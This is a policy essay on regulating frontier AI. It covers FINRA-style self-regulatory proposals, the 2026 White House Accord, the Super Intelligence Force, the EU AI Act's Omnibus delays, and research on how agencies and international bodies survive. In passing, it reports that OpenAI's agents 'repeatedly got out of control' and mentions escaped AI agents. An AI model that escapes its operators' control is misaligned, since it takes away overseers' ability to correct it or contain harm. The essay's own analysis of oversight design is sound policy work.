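Demis Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have his proposed watchdog running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, according to Fortune (2026). Dario Amodei had suggested an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, and Hassabis told the Los Angeles Times that he considered their ideas compatible (*DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, 2026). This unusual agreement among rivals could mean that they all see the same danger, or that they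 all expect to be comfortable with the result. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei also want one US system to set the terms instead of a patchwork of state rules, so such a body could become an argument for preempting state laws.

The White House was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop. Claims Journal reported that it would put the new body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, and give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. Banks are worried about AI hacking, so they might want stricter tests than developers do. But the SEC mostly protects investors and has little experience with biological weapons.

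In April, Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student, published the most detailed legal design in a Lawfare essay, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Thomas (2026) wants Congress to make membership compulsory because, he argues, voluntary promises give way under competition. He cites Anthropic, which gave up an important safety commitment because competitors were racing ahead, and OpenAI, which cut its testing time. A statute could also protect the developers' cooperation from antitrust law.

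| | Hassabis | White House plan, July 2026 | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor** | Federal government | SEC | A new federal agency |
| **Membership** | Voluntary at first, later a condition of selling in the US | Undisclosed | Compulsory by statute |
| **Money** | Mostly from industry | Undecided | Fees from developers |
| **Board** | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Undisclosed | One seat for each company, plus independent directors |
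| **Main power** | Review before release | Undecided | Can suspend models, fine developers or ban them |

FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC has to approve the important ones. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas would copy this arrangement so that an AI body could replace an outdated test in days. The AI body could also pay market salaries, because its money would not come through Congress. FINRA has a budget of $1.3 billion, nearly as large as the SEC's. Opponents are now challenging FINRA's powers in court.

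FINRA's history also shows that self-regulators can struggle to police their own members. In 1994 researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted certain popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar, such as 20⅛. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. If competition would have cut the gap to an eighth, a customer who bought and later sold 1,000 shares paid $125 too much. The dealers' own association, FINRA's predecessor, was responsible for policing them. The SEC later required the association to have more outsiders on its board.

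Thomas accepts that an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, each with enormous political influence, whereas FINRA has more than 3,000. He thinks the small number also makes supervision easier, because officials can watch a dozen companies closely. This does make fraud by a single member easier to catch, but it helps less when the members share an interest, because a dozen companies can agree on a weak test much more easily than 3,000 can. He argues more convincingly that such a body would do little to keep out competitors, because training a frontier model already costs billions and compliance would add relatively little.

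In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, Graham Steele (2026) argues that self-regulatory organisations can have a narrow role but should not replace public oversight. Thomas would partly agree, because his plan gives a public agency final authority over every rule and penalty. Hassabis is much vaguer about the supervisor's powers.

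### Remedies against capture

Nguyen and colleagues want to build a FINRA-style body but raise five objections to the proposals. Industry money would threaten its independence. Its findings could become national security secrets, and spies could target it. Foreign governments and the public may not accept its verdicts. It would have no guaranteed access to models and too few experts. Finally, the science of testing is immature.

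Some of their remedies have little to do with money. They would divide findings from the start into public ratings, confidential reports for the developer, and classified details. Had CAISI used such a system, officials worried about secrets could have withheld the details without stopping publication altogether. They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups to give the body legitimacy, and have it certify a developer's testing and monitoring procedures rather than a model on one particular day. Certifying procedures is sensible while tests are poor, but a developer can follow an excellent procedure and still release a dangerous model.

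The remedies aimed directly at capture are harder to judge, because nobody has tried them on a body that tests frontier AI.

Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing tools, but only neutral funders could pay the people who decide what "safe" and "tested" mean. They compare the alternative to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold risky bonds also paid the agencies that rated them. Standards need less neutral money than testing would, since writing them takes people while testing takes expensive computers. Forty specialists at $400,000 each would still cost $16 million a year, more than CAISI's whole budget, so new funding would be needed. If it came from an annual appropriation, politicians would gain the influence that companies had lost. Companies would also keep some influence, because if their tools can measure only some dangers,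 the standards will tend to concentrate on those.

Another remedy is to tie funding to access. A developer would promise several years of both in one agreement, covering even the models it uses only internally, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. This deals with slow, deniable pressure better than any of the other remedies. But a developer that wanted to leave could still break the agreement, and the body would then lose money and access together. If five companies each paid $40 million, one departure would remove a fifth of the budget and access to the model that most needed testing. An agreement is a poor substitute for a legal duty, but it is much better than permission for one release at a time.

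**Public majorities on boards.** FINRA's rules require public members to outnumber industry ones. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members' own conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from public priorities. On a board with seven public members and six from industry, one public member who hopes for a consulting contract can swing a vote to industry. Academic capture came up in ten interviews, which suggests that academics are not automatically neutral either. Strict disclosure of shares, grants and fees would help. Independent staff would also help, because part-time board members who get all their technical briefings from developers can lack the knowledge to question them, even with a majority. Most bodies should still have a public majority as a minimum, but it does not prove that a board is independent.

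**Limits on moving to industry.** An inspector who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to be lenient with it. Nguyen and colleagues propose combining conflict rules with scholarships and stable careers, so that evaluators don't treat the work as a step toward a job at a frontier company. A long ban on taking industry jobs would probably do more harm than good. For a tester who earns $200,000 and could earn $800,000 at a developer, a two-year ban would cost up to $1.2 million, and many good candidates would refuse the job. The revolving door was also not among the six channels that Wei's experts named most often. A narrower rule looks better, such as a one-year ban on joining any company whose model the tester has recently evaluated.

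Institutions also need rules for staff who come from developers. Thomas proposes borrowing developers' staff to help write audit rules. These employees have knowledge that outsiders lack, but they would be helping to write rules for their own employers. They could advise on how a test works without voting on the score a model needs to pass.

Wei and colleagues recommend building up technical expertise in government and civil society. This is slower than making rules about boards or jobs, but it directly reduces dependence on developers, because a body that can write its own tests has less need to ask a developer what the results mean.

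### The White House Accord

The Trump administration chose something much weaker than any of the FINRA plans. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, which the president called "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, internal teams to run those controls, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

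The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when officials met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its team and hire an auditor by December 31. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

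The dates are an improvement, because outsiders can now see who kept them, but no date is set for publishing what the auditors find. The companies may also hire their auditors a month before they have settled the minimum standards, which they will write themselves. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, which was the problem with credit ratings.

The Federal Trade Commission could still bring a case against a company that advertised its compliance with the Accord and then dropped its controls, because the commission has long treated a broken public promise to customers as deception. However, the commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force that runs the Accord, and such a case would embarrass the president who signed it.

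That task force is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the SEC, chairs it. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Bessent is also a member, so the task force includes at least one supporter of a FINRA-style body. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, writes that Clayton may let industry leaders establish a self-regulatory organisation.

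The Force's charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force commissioned a study of AI risks and is building a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". But they discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, and Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the charter asks for improvements "under existing authorities". Clayton has argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence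 Force'*.

The Force is therefore a coordinating committee with no power of its own to demand a model or a document. But it has access to the president, and its members run agencies that can investigate companies, so a developer would be unwise to ignore it. A future president could abolish it quickly.

The Accord and the Force could substitute for a law. A senator who dislikes the FRONTIER Act can now say that the companies have already promised audits and that Congress should wait for the Force's report, which will arrive just as the new Congress gets to work. But OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules three weeks before it signed the Accord, so at least one signatory had publicly called voluntary commitments insufficient. A better sign of substitution would be companies or legislators citing the Accord as a reason to vote against a particular bill.

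### The chemical industry's experience

The best-known test of this kind of pledge comes from the chemical industry. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the industry feared new laws. The American chemical manufacturers' association adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988. Members had to commit to codes on pollution, accidents and transport, but in the early years no outsider checked whether they complied, and there were no explicit penalties.

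Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the reports of toxic releases that American factories must file with the government to compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and adjusted for each factory's size and products. Members polluted more than comparable companies. Pollution fell across the industry during those years, but members improved more slowly than non-members.

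King and Lenox concluded that a scheme without sanctions attracts companies that want a good reputation without spending money to earn it. If customers can't tell careful members from careless ones, a careless company gets the same benefit while spending less. Comparing members with non-members has limits, because companies chose whether to join and those with the worst reputations had the most to gain. Their records might have been even worse outside the programme. The programme may also have done more to reduce other dangers, as a 2013 study by Jason Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found that it reduced accidents. This would make sense, since an explosion at one plant damages the whole industry's reputation and gives members a reason to put pressure on each other, while slow pollution mostly doesn't.

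AI resembles both cases. A catastrophe at one developer would hurt the rest, so they have some reason to police each other's worst risks. They have much less reason to report a rival's minor failures or to delay their own products. The Accord includes outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked at the start, but like Responsible Care, it has no penalties.

Supporters of voluntary schemes reply that these schemes can prepare the way for binding rules. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety plans voluntarily before California's SB 53 required large developers to do so. Legislators could see that such plans were practical, and companies could hardly claim otherwise. A voluntary period also lets a body make its early mistakes before anyone has to obey it, which is useful in AI because the tests are still immature.

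Hassabis relies on this argument. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* quotes him as wanting his review to become compulsory "once the assessment protocol is shown to be effective and robust". But he gives no date, so opponents could always argue that the tests needed another year of work. Supporters would then have to win a new vote in Congress to make the review binding. If Congress instead passed a law at the outset that made the review compulsory after 18 months, opponents would need the votes to stop it.

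## Delay and refusal to take part: the European Union and international bodies

Legislators can vote to change a date already fixed in law. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, set a starting date for every duty. In July 2026, six days before most of the rules for high-risk AI systems were due to start, an amending law postponed them to December 2027.

Delay is an attractive demand because opponents can ask for it without arguing that the law is wrong. If compliance would cost a company €6 million a year, a 16-month delay saves it €8 million. Delay also gives a new Parliament or Commission time to weaken the duties before they begin. International bodies face a more basic problem, because a powerful state can decline to take part.

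### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A company selling hiring software would have had duties, but the developer of the model inside it would have had few. Member states and the European Parliament wanted to add duties for developers, and much of the lobbying then focused on those duties.

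In a 2022 paper that *TIME* later published, OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's draft AI Act, and took this back within days. The next month, executives from more than 150 companies, including Renault and Heineken, warned that the draft would damage European competitiveness.

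The most serious opposition came from governments, because they had votes. In November 2023, when negotiations were nearly over, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties on these models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. One of Mistral's advisers was a former French digital minister.

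That December's compromise kept binding duties but split them into two tiers. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

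The Act describes these duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. The Commission published it on July 10, 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties began. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations had taken part in the drafting. Two watchdog groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model developers got dedicated workshops with the drafters while most other participants did not.

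Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. His objection has some merit, because regulators can come to treat a voluntary code as the correct interpretation of a vague law, even though no legislature voted on the code's details. But Meta still had to obey the Act, and the Commission had warned that companies that didn't sign might get more requests for information.

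OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all signed, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, so Meta's refusal did limited damage. If the other large developers had also refused, the Commission would have had to work out with each company separately what counted as adequate testing.

### The call for a pause and the Omnibus

On July 3, 2025, a week before the code appeared, the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied the next day that there would be no pause.

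On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on June 16, and it entered into force on July 27, three days after publication, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The process took eight months, compared with more than three years for the original AI Act.

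Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says it is incomplete to describe the Omnibus as a postponement of the AI Act, as many people do, because much of the Act already applied and the Omnibus left most of it in place.

| Duty or power | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
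| Commission's power to fine those developers | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
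| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The EU's new ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes is fairly strict. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that it can cover a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and the safeguards don't reliably prevent them. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

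Some effects of the postponement will be permanent. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new starting date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches software for ranking job applicants in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Under the original timetable, the company would have had to launch the software by August 2026 to get the same exemption.

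### The dispute over standards

According to Legal 500, the Omnibus's recitals give two reasons for the postponement: late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A harmonised standard turns a legal phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into something an engineer can check, and a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for these standards in 2023, but they missed their 2025 deadline. Without standards, a small company would have had to guess what the law required, perhaps with help from expensive lawyers.

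More than 120 civil society groups, however, opposed the Commission's wider digital package, which also affected data protection, calling it a historic rollback of digital rights. They argued that the Commission had given in to industry and left people exposed for longer to systems that can keep them from getting a job or a loan. BISI's *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks* also describes the Omnibus as a retreat from the EU's "regulation-first" approach, though it accepts that neither the standards nor the bodies that assess compliance were ready.

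The pattern of postponements supports the Commission's account to some extent. Companies had also asked for a pause on the duties for general-purpose models, but didn't get one. They already had a finished code explaining those duties, while the standards for the high-risk duties were still missing. If the Commission had cared only about pleasing industry, it would probably have postponed both sets of duties.

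But the Act didn't require companies to wait for standards. It also allowed the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if standards were late, so postponement was a choice. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half the members of the main standards committee came from companies or consultancies. This doesn't show that these members slowed the work on purpose, but many companies wanted the delay that late standards brought. Late standards can explain which duties the Commission postponed, and industry pressure may explain why it preferred postponement to writing the specifications.

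The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of the full high-risk system and into the separate law on machines, a change that had little to do with late standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* gives the official reason that the two laws might overlap, and states that the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, which should apply by August 2028. Machinery makers formally keep most of the obligations, but the protection now depends on further legislation.

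The legislators improved the Commission's proposal in one respect. The Commission wanted the duties to start some months after it confirmed that standards were available, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as a final limit. The enacted version uses fixed dates, so nobody can delay the start by slowing a standards committee. New legislation could still postpone the duties again. If companies expect that, they will put off their preparations, and in late 2027 they will be able to say truthfully that they aren't ready.

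### The AI Office after August 2026

The Omnibus did not delay the European AI Office's powers over frontier developers, so the Office has been able to inspect their models and fine them since August 2, 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that national authorities supervise most other AI systems. The Office's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so even a small developer with €100 million in sales could owe €15 million rather than €3 million.

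The evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office can demand access to a model but may lack enough people to test it properly, which is nearly the opposite of the larger British institute's problem.

The Office began by formally requesting information from companies. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal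 talks with the Office. Arab 48 instead links the figure of 30 to the safety questions. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law, but if the answers are inadequate, the Office can then evaluate the model.

The Commission took a sharper tone after OpenAI's agents repeatedly got out of control. On September 11 Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to "get their house in order". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that Regnier also said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely entirely on what companies tell it.

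By November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions about their safety incidents, according to a report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. An open letter from three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. The letter pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest largely on developers' descriptions of their own work. If the Office never checks those descriptions, developers could gain another delay without any change to the law.

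### The American refusal

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI's opportunities and risks once a year. The panel cannot make rules or prescribe policies. The Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions and only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to the Associated Press.

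Some serious arguments support the American position. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, so governments with no frontier developers could outvote the few that have them. China could use the process to slow American companies while ignoring it at home. A panel that only summarises science may also lead to binding rules later. The UN's climate panel has never written a law, but its reports have shaped climate treaties. These are good reasons to oppose an international regulator, but weaker reasons to oppose a panel whose reports any government can ignore.

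The United States does accept international talks when it has more control over them. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. China called it simply an AI dialogue. The two governments can settle some things faster than 193 countries could, and a warning about an escaped AI agent might have to arrive within hours. But such a dialogue has no independent staff to test models or publish findings, other countries have no seat, and either government can end it by not attending.

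European leaders prefer something more permanent. António Costa, the president of the European Council, asked that the UN have a "central role" in AI standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). The EU renewed its efforts after the American midterms and is also working through the G7 and G20, but Uuk notes that it had not persuaded Trump. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, which would face the same difficulty.

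### Working without the most important member

How much a body can do without a powerful state depends on what it needed from that state. Money is the easiest thing to replace. The United States paid 22% of the budget of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, when it stopped contributing in 2011. If a body loses 22% of its budget, the remaining members can fill the gap by each paying about 28% more. UNESCO's staff led its response to the crisis, according to *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020). When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency's staff lobbied other governments for larger pledges and kept it running.

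An international body can partly replace the expertise it loses when a government refuses to take part, because that country's scientists can still join. The UN panel's 40 members include two Americans. They don't need the US government's permission to read published research, compare national test results or state where experts disagree.

Access to unreleased models is much harder to replace, since most frontier developers are American. An AI inspectorate without the United States would have much the same problem as four international river commissions had after Germany withdrew from them in November 1936. Three of them, for the Elbe, the Oder and the Danube, never met again, although nobody formally dissolved them (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2021). The Rhine commission survived and still exists. A commission can't do much for shipping on the Elbe if the country that controls most of the river's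 navigable length won't cooperate.

The EU can partly avoid refusals to take part because American developers must follow its rules to sell in the European market. A company with €4 billion in European sales will usually spend €50 million on compliance to keep them. But companies can also offer Europeans fewer products, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its new models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Market access also gives the EU little influence over models that companies use only internally, which can cause incidents too.

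Research on withdrawals is mildly encouraging. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that the larger the share of members that leave, the more likely an organisation is to die, but that the departure of a region's dominant state is associated with survival. Many of those states later return, often after reforms. The link with survival may exist because dominant states bother to leave publicly only when an organisation is strong enough to matter, and such organisations are more likely to survive anyway. It therefore doesn't show that losing a dominant member helps.

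### Which international organisations survive

In an earlier article, from 2020, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni followed all 561 international organisations that states had founded between 1815 and 2005 with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and regular meetings. She counted 218 of them (39%) as dead by 2015, at an average age of 23. An organisation counted as dead if its members dissolved it, its treaty expired, it merged into another, a substantially different successor replaced it, or it showed no activity for more than ten years. About 100 of the deaths were mergers or replacements, so some of the work often continued.

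Organisations open to all countries survived much better than regional ones. Those with many members also survived better than those with few, and technical and scientific organisations survived better than economic ones. The International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865, has all three advantages and survived both world wars. Older organisations were also less likely to dissolve than younger ones.

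Debre and Dijkstra distinguished the death of an organisation from its replacement or its integration into another body. They drew a sample of 150 organisations from a list of 534, adding some prominent ones such as the UN and NATO, and followed them from 1815 to 2014. By the end, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced, 9 had been merged into another organisation and 89 still existed.

The clearest difference was the size of the secretariat. Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff were much less likely to die. In the model that covers 1945 to 2014 and allows for factors such as war, wealth and democracy, the coefficient for a large staff is −2.22. This implies that, at any given age, an organisation with a large secretariat has about 11% (e^−2.22) of the risk of death of one with a small secretariat. Only four large organisations in the sample died, including the League of Nations.

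Debre and Dijkstra also expected flexible treaties to help organisations survive, because members could adapt an organisation instead of abandoning it. But clauses on withdrawal and amendment had no significant effect. Organisations with majority voting had a high risk of death in their first years and a lower one later. The number of members made no significant difference, although it had mattered in the larger study. The two studies defined death differently and controlled for different things, so neither result simply refutes the other.

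*The Death of Major International Organizations* confirms that major organisations are less likely to die than minor ones, but identifies 21 major ones that have died since 1815. Counts of surviving organisations can also overstate how many are active. *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020), by the political scientist Julia Gray, argues that dividing organisations into alive and dead misses those that continue without doing much. The three river commissions that stopped meeting in 1936 continued to exist legally for years.

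### Why copying a survivor may not help

Debre and Dijkstra claim only to have found a relationship between an organisation's staff size and its survival. They acknowledge that governments give large staffs to organisations they already value, and that these organisations may survive because of that support rather than their size. The finding therefore does not show that a new AI body should hire 51 people as soon as possible.

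Suppose that powerful states want 40 out of 100 organisations and don't much care about the other 60. The wanted ones have a 90% chance of surviving and the others 40%, regardless of staff size. The states give large secretariats to 36 of the wanted organisations and to 6 of the others. We would then expect 83% of the organisations with large staffs to survive, but only 43% of those with small ones. Staff size would seem to matter a great deal, but hiring more people for an unwanted organisation would leave its chance of survival at 40%.

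A large membership may similarly be a result of an organisation's survival rather than a cause of it, because successful organisations attract members for decades. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni herself warns about this.

Missing records could also exaggerate the importance of staff size. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of their 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers were for organisations that had failed. They counted an organisation as small if the literature on it gave no sign of a large staff. Some failed organisations may therefore have been counted as small only because nobody described them in detail. But Debre and Dijkstra checked older yearbooks and found that few organisations moved between the small and large categories over time, which makes it less likely that the failing ones had shrunk.

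These studies also cover treaty organisations that states set up directly. They would not count the UN panel or the AI Office as separate cases, because the panel is an offshoot of an existing organisation and the Office is part of the Commission. UNESCO and the refugee agency make it plausible that capable staff help a body survive the loss of a large donor. But other governments were willing to fund those agencies, and a new AI body would first have to find governments willing to do the same.

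## Protecting a body's money, leadership and legal powers

The founders of an AI safety body can write some protection into the law that creates it. Political scientists use "insulation" to mean features that make a body harder for current politicians or industry to control. American legislators have tried many such features on older agencies, but the Supreme Court has weakened several of them since 2020.

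### Five forms of insulation

A statute protects a body like the fictional Frontier Inspection Board from closure by the executive, a protection that CAISI lacks. To get the statute passed, supporters have to make the concessions that Moe described. The statute may also cause problems later, if the technology changes and supporters can't find the votes to update the Board's powers.

A body is harder to defund if its money comes from outside annual appropriations, such as from fees, another institution's income, or a standing law that pays out a sum every year. Its funding then continues even when Congress can't agree on appropriations. However, Congress loses a yearly chance to question the body's work, and fees make the body depend on the companies it supervises.

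A fixed term with a limit on dismissal stops a president from firing a head merely for annoying him. The usual wording allows removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A head who began a five-year term in January 2027 could stay until January 2032, three years into the next presidency. The same protection would make a mediocre or mistaken head almost as hard to remove.

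A board with several members protects a body against one hostile appointee. If the board has five members and one term ends each year, a new president cannot appoint a majority until the third year. Many boards also limit how many members may come from one party. But five people take longer to decide than one, which matters if they have only hours to rule on whether a developer must shut down a model. A board with too many vacancies may be unable to act at all.

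Statutory duties with deadlines are meant to guard against an agency head who does nothing. Someone with a legal stake can ask a court to order an agency to do what its statute requires. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), however, the Supreme Court limited such orders to specific actions that the law requires. A court could enforce "publish a summary of each evaluation within 60 days", but not "promote the safe development of AI". Staff must meet the deadlines even when more urgent work comes up, though, and some duties remain in force after they stop being useful.

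Most of these features protect a body from politicians, but industry can be just as much of a threat. For example, a commissioner whom no president can fire may still hope for a job at a company she regulates. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, argued that lawyers focus on formal independence from the president and largely ignore the reason for it, which is often fear of capture. She identified five "equalizing factors" that help when an industry presses hard on an agency and hardly anyone presses back. They concern things such as the agency's funding source, its staff's ties to industry, and its relations with other agencies and state enforcers.

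### How long American agencies last

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), the political scientist David Lewis tested whether such protections help agencies survive. He counted the agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory commissions and research institutions. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997 (59%, although the article prints 62%). Herbert Kaufman had earlier found only 27 closures among 421 agencies, partly because his sample left out agencies that were both created and closed between his two chosen dates, 1923 and 1973.

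Lewis then estimated what changed the hazard rate, the chance that an open agency will close at a given time. Agencies with their own statutes had about half the hazard rate of those the executive created alone. If agencies without statutes each had a 5% chance of closing every year, 36% of them would still be open after 20 years, compared with 60% of those with statutes.

Politics also had a large effect. The hazard rate rose by about 67% when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when the parties shared power. It more than tripled when one party had held both at the agency's creation and the other party now held both. Having a separate line in the federal budget, Lewis's rough measure of size, made no significant difference. In the research on international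 organisations, by contrast, those with large staffs survived better.

A second article by Lewis, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), examined four more features: exemption from the president's power to reorganise agencies, exemption from normal White House budget review, fixed terms, and limits on members from one party. Lewis found that insulated agencies lasted significantly longer. He argued that this was partly because they are hard to close and partly because Congress has less reason to close them. An agency that the president can't steer should stay closer to what the middle of Congress wants, which changes slowly. Lewis assumed this closeness because nobody had a good measure of agencies' policies.

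Congress may also both insulate and defend the agencies it cares about most, which would make insulation look more effective than it is. The data also include closures that were not defeats. Four narcotics agencies count as dead because the government merged their work into the Drug Enforcement Administration, a change that supporters of strict enforcement preferred. An agency that only changed its name counts as alive, so CAISI would too, even though it has stopped publishing. These studies show that insulated agencies tend to last longer, but they can't show whether those agencies did their jobs.

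### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a better test of that, because its founders expected attacks and designed it to resist them. When the bureau was new, Metzger (2011) pointed out in *Designing Agency Independence* that it would show how well theories of agency structure worked in practice.

Congress created the CFPB in 2010, after the financial crisis, to police products such as mortgages, credit cards and payday loans. It had one director with a five-year term, whom the president could dismiss only for cause. Congress placed it inside the Federal Reserve, the central bank, but barred the Federal Reserve from interfering in its work. The director could draw money from the Federal Reserve each year without asking Congress, up to 12% of the bank's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. State attorneys general could also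 enforce much of the law.

Opponents of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau first targeted its leadership. In 2011, 44 Republican senators, enough to block a vote, said they would not confirm a director until Congress replaced the post with a board and funded the bureau through annual appropriations. Without a director, the bureau could not fully use its powers over companies that weren't banks, such as payday lenders. President Obama appointed Richard Cordray during a Senate recess in January 2012, but the Senate did not confirm him until July 2013.

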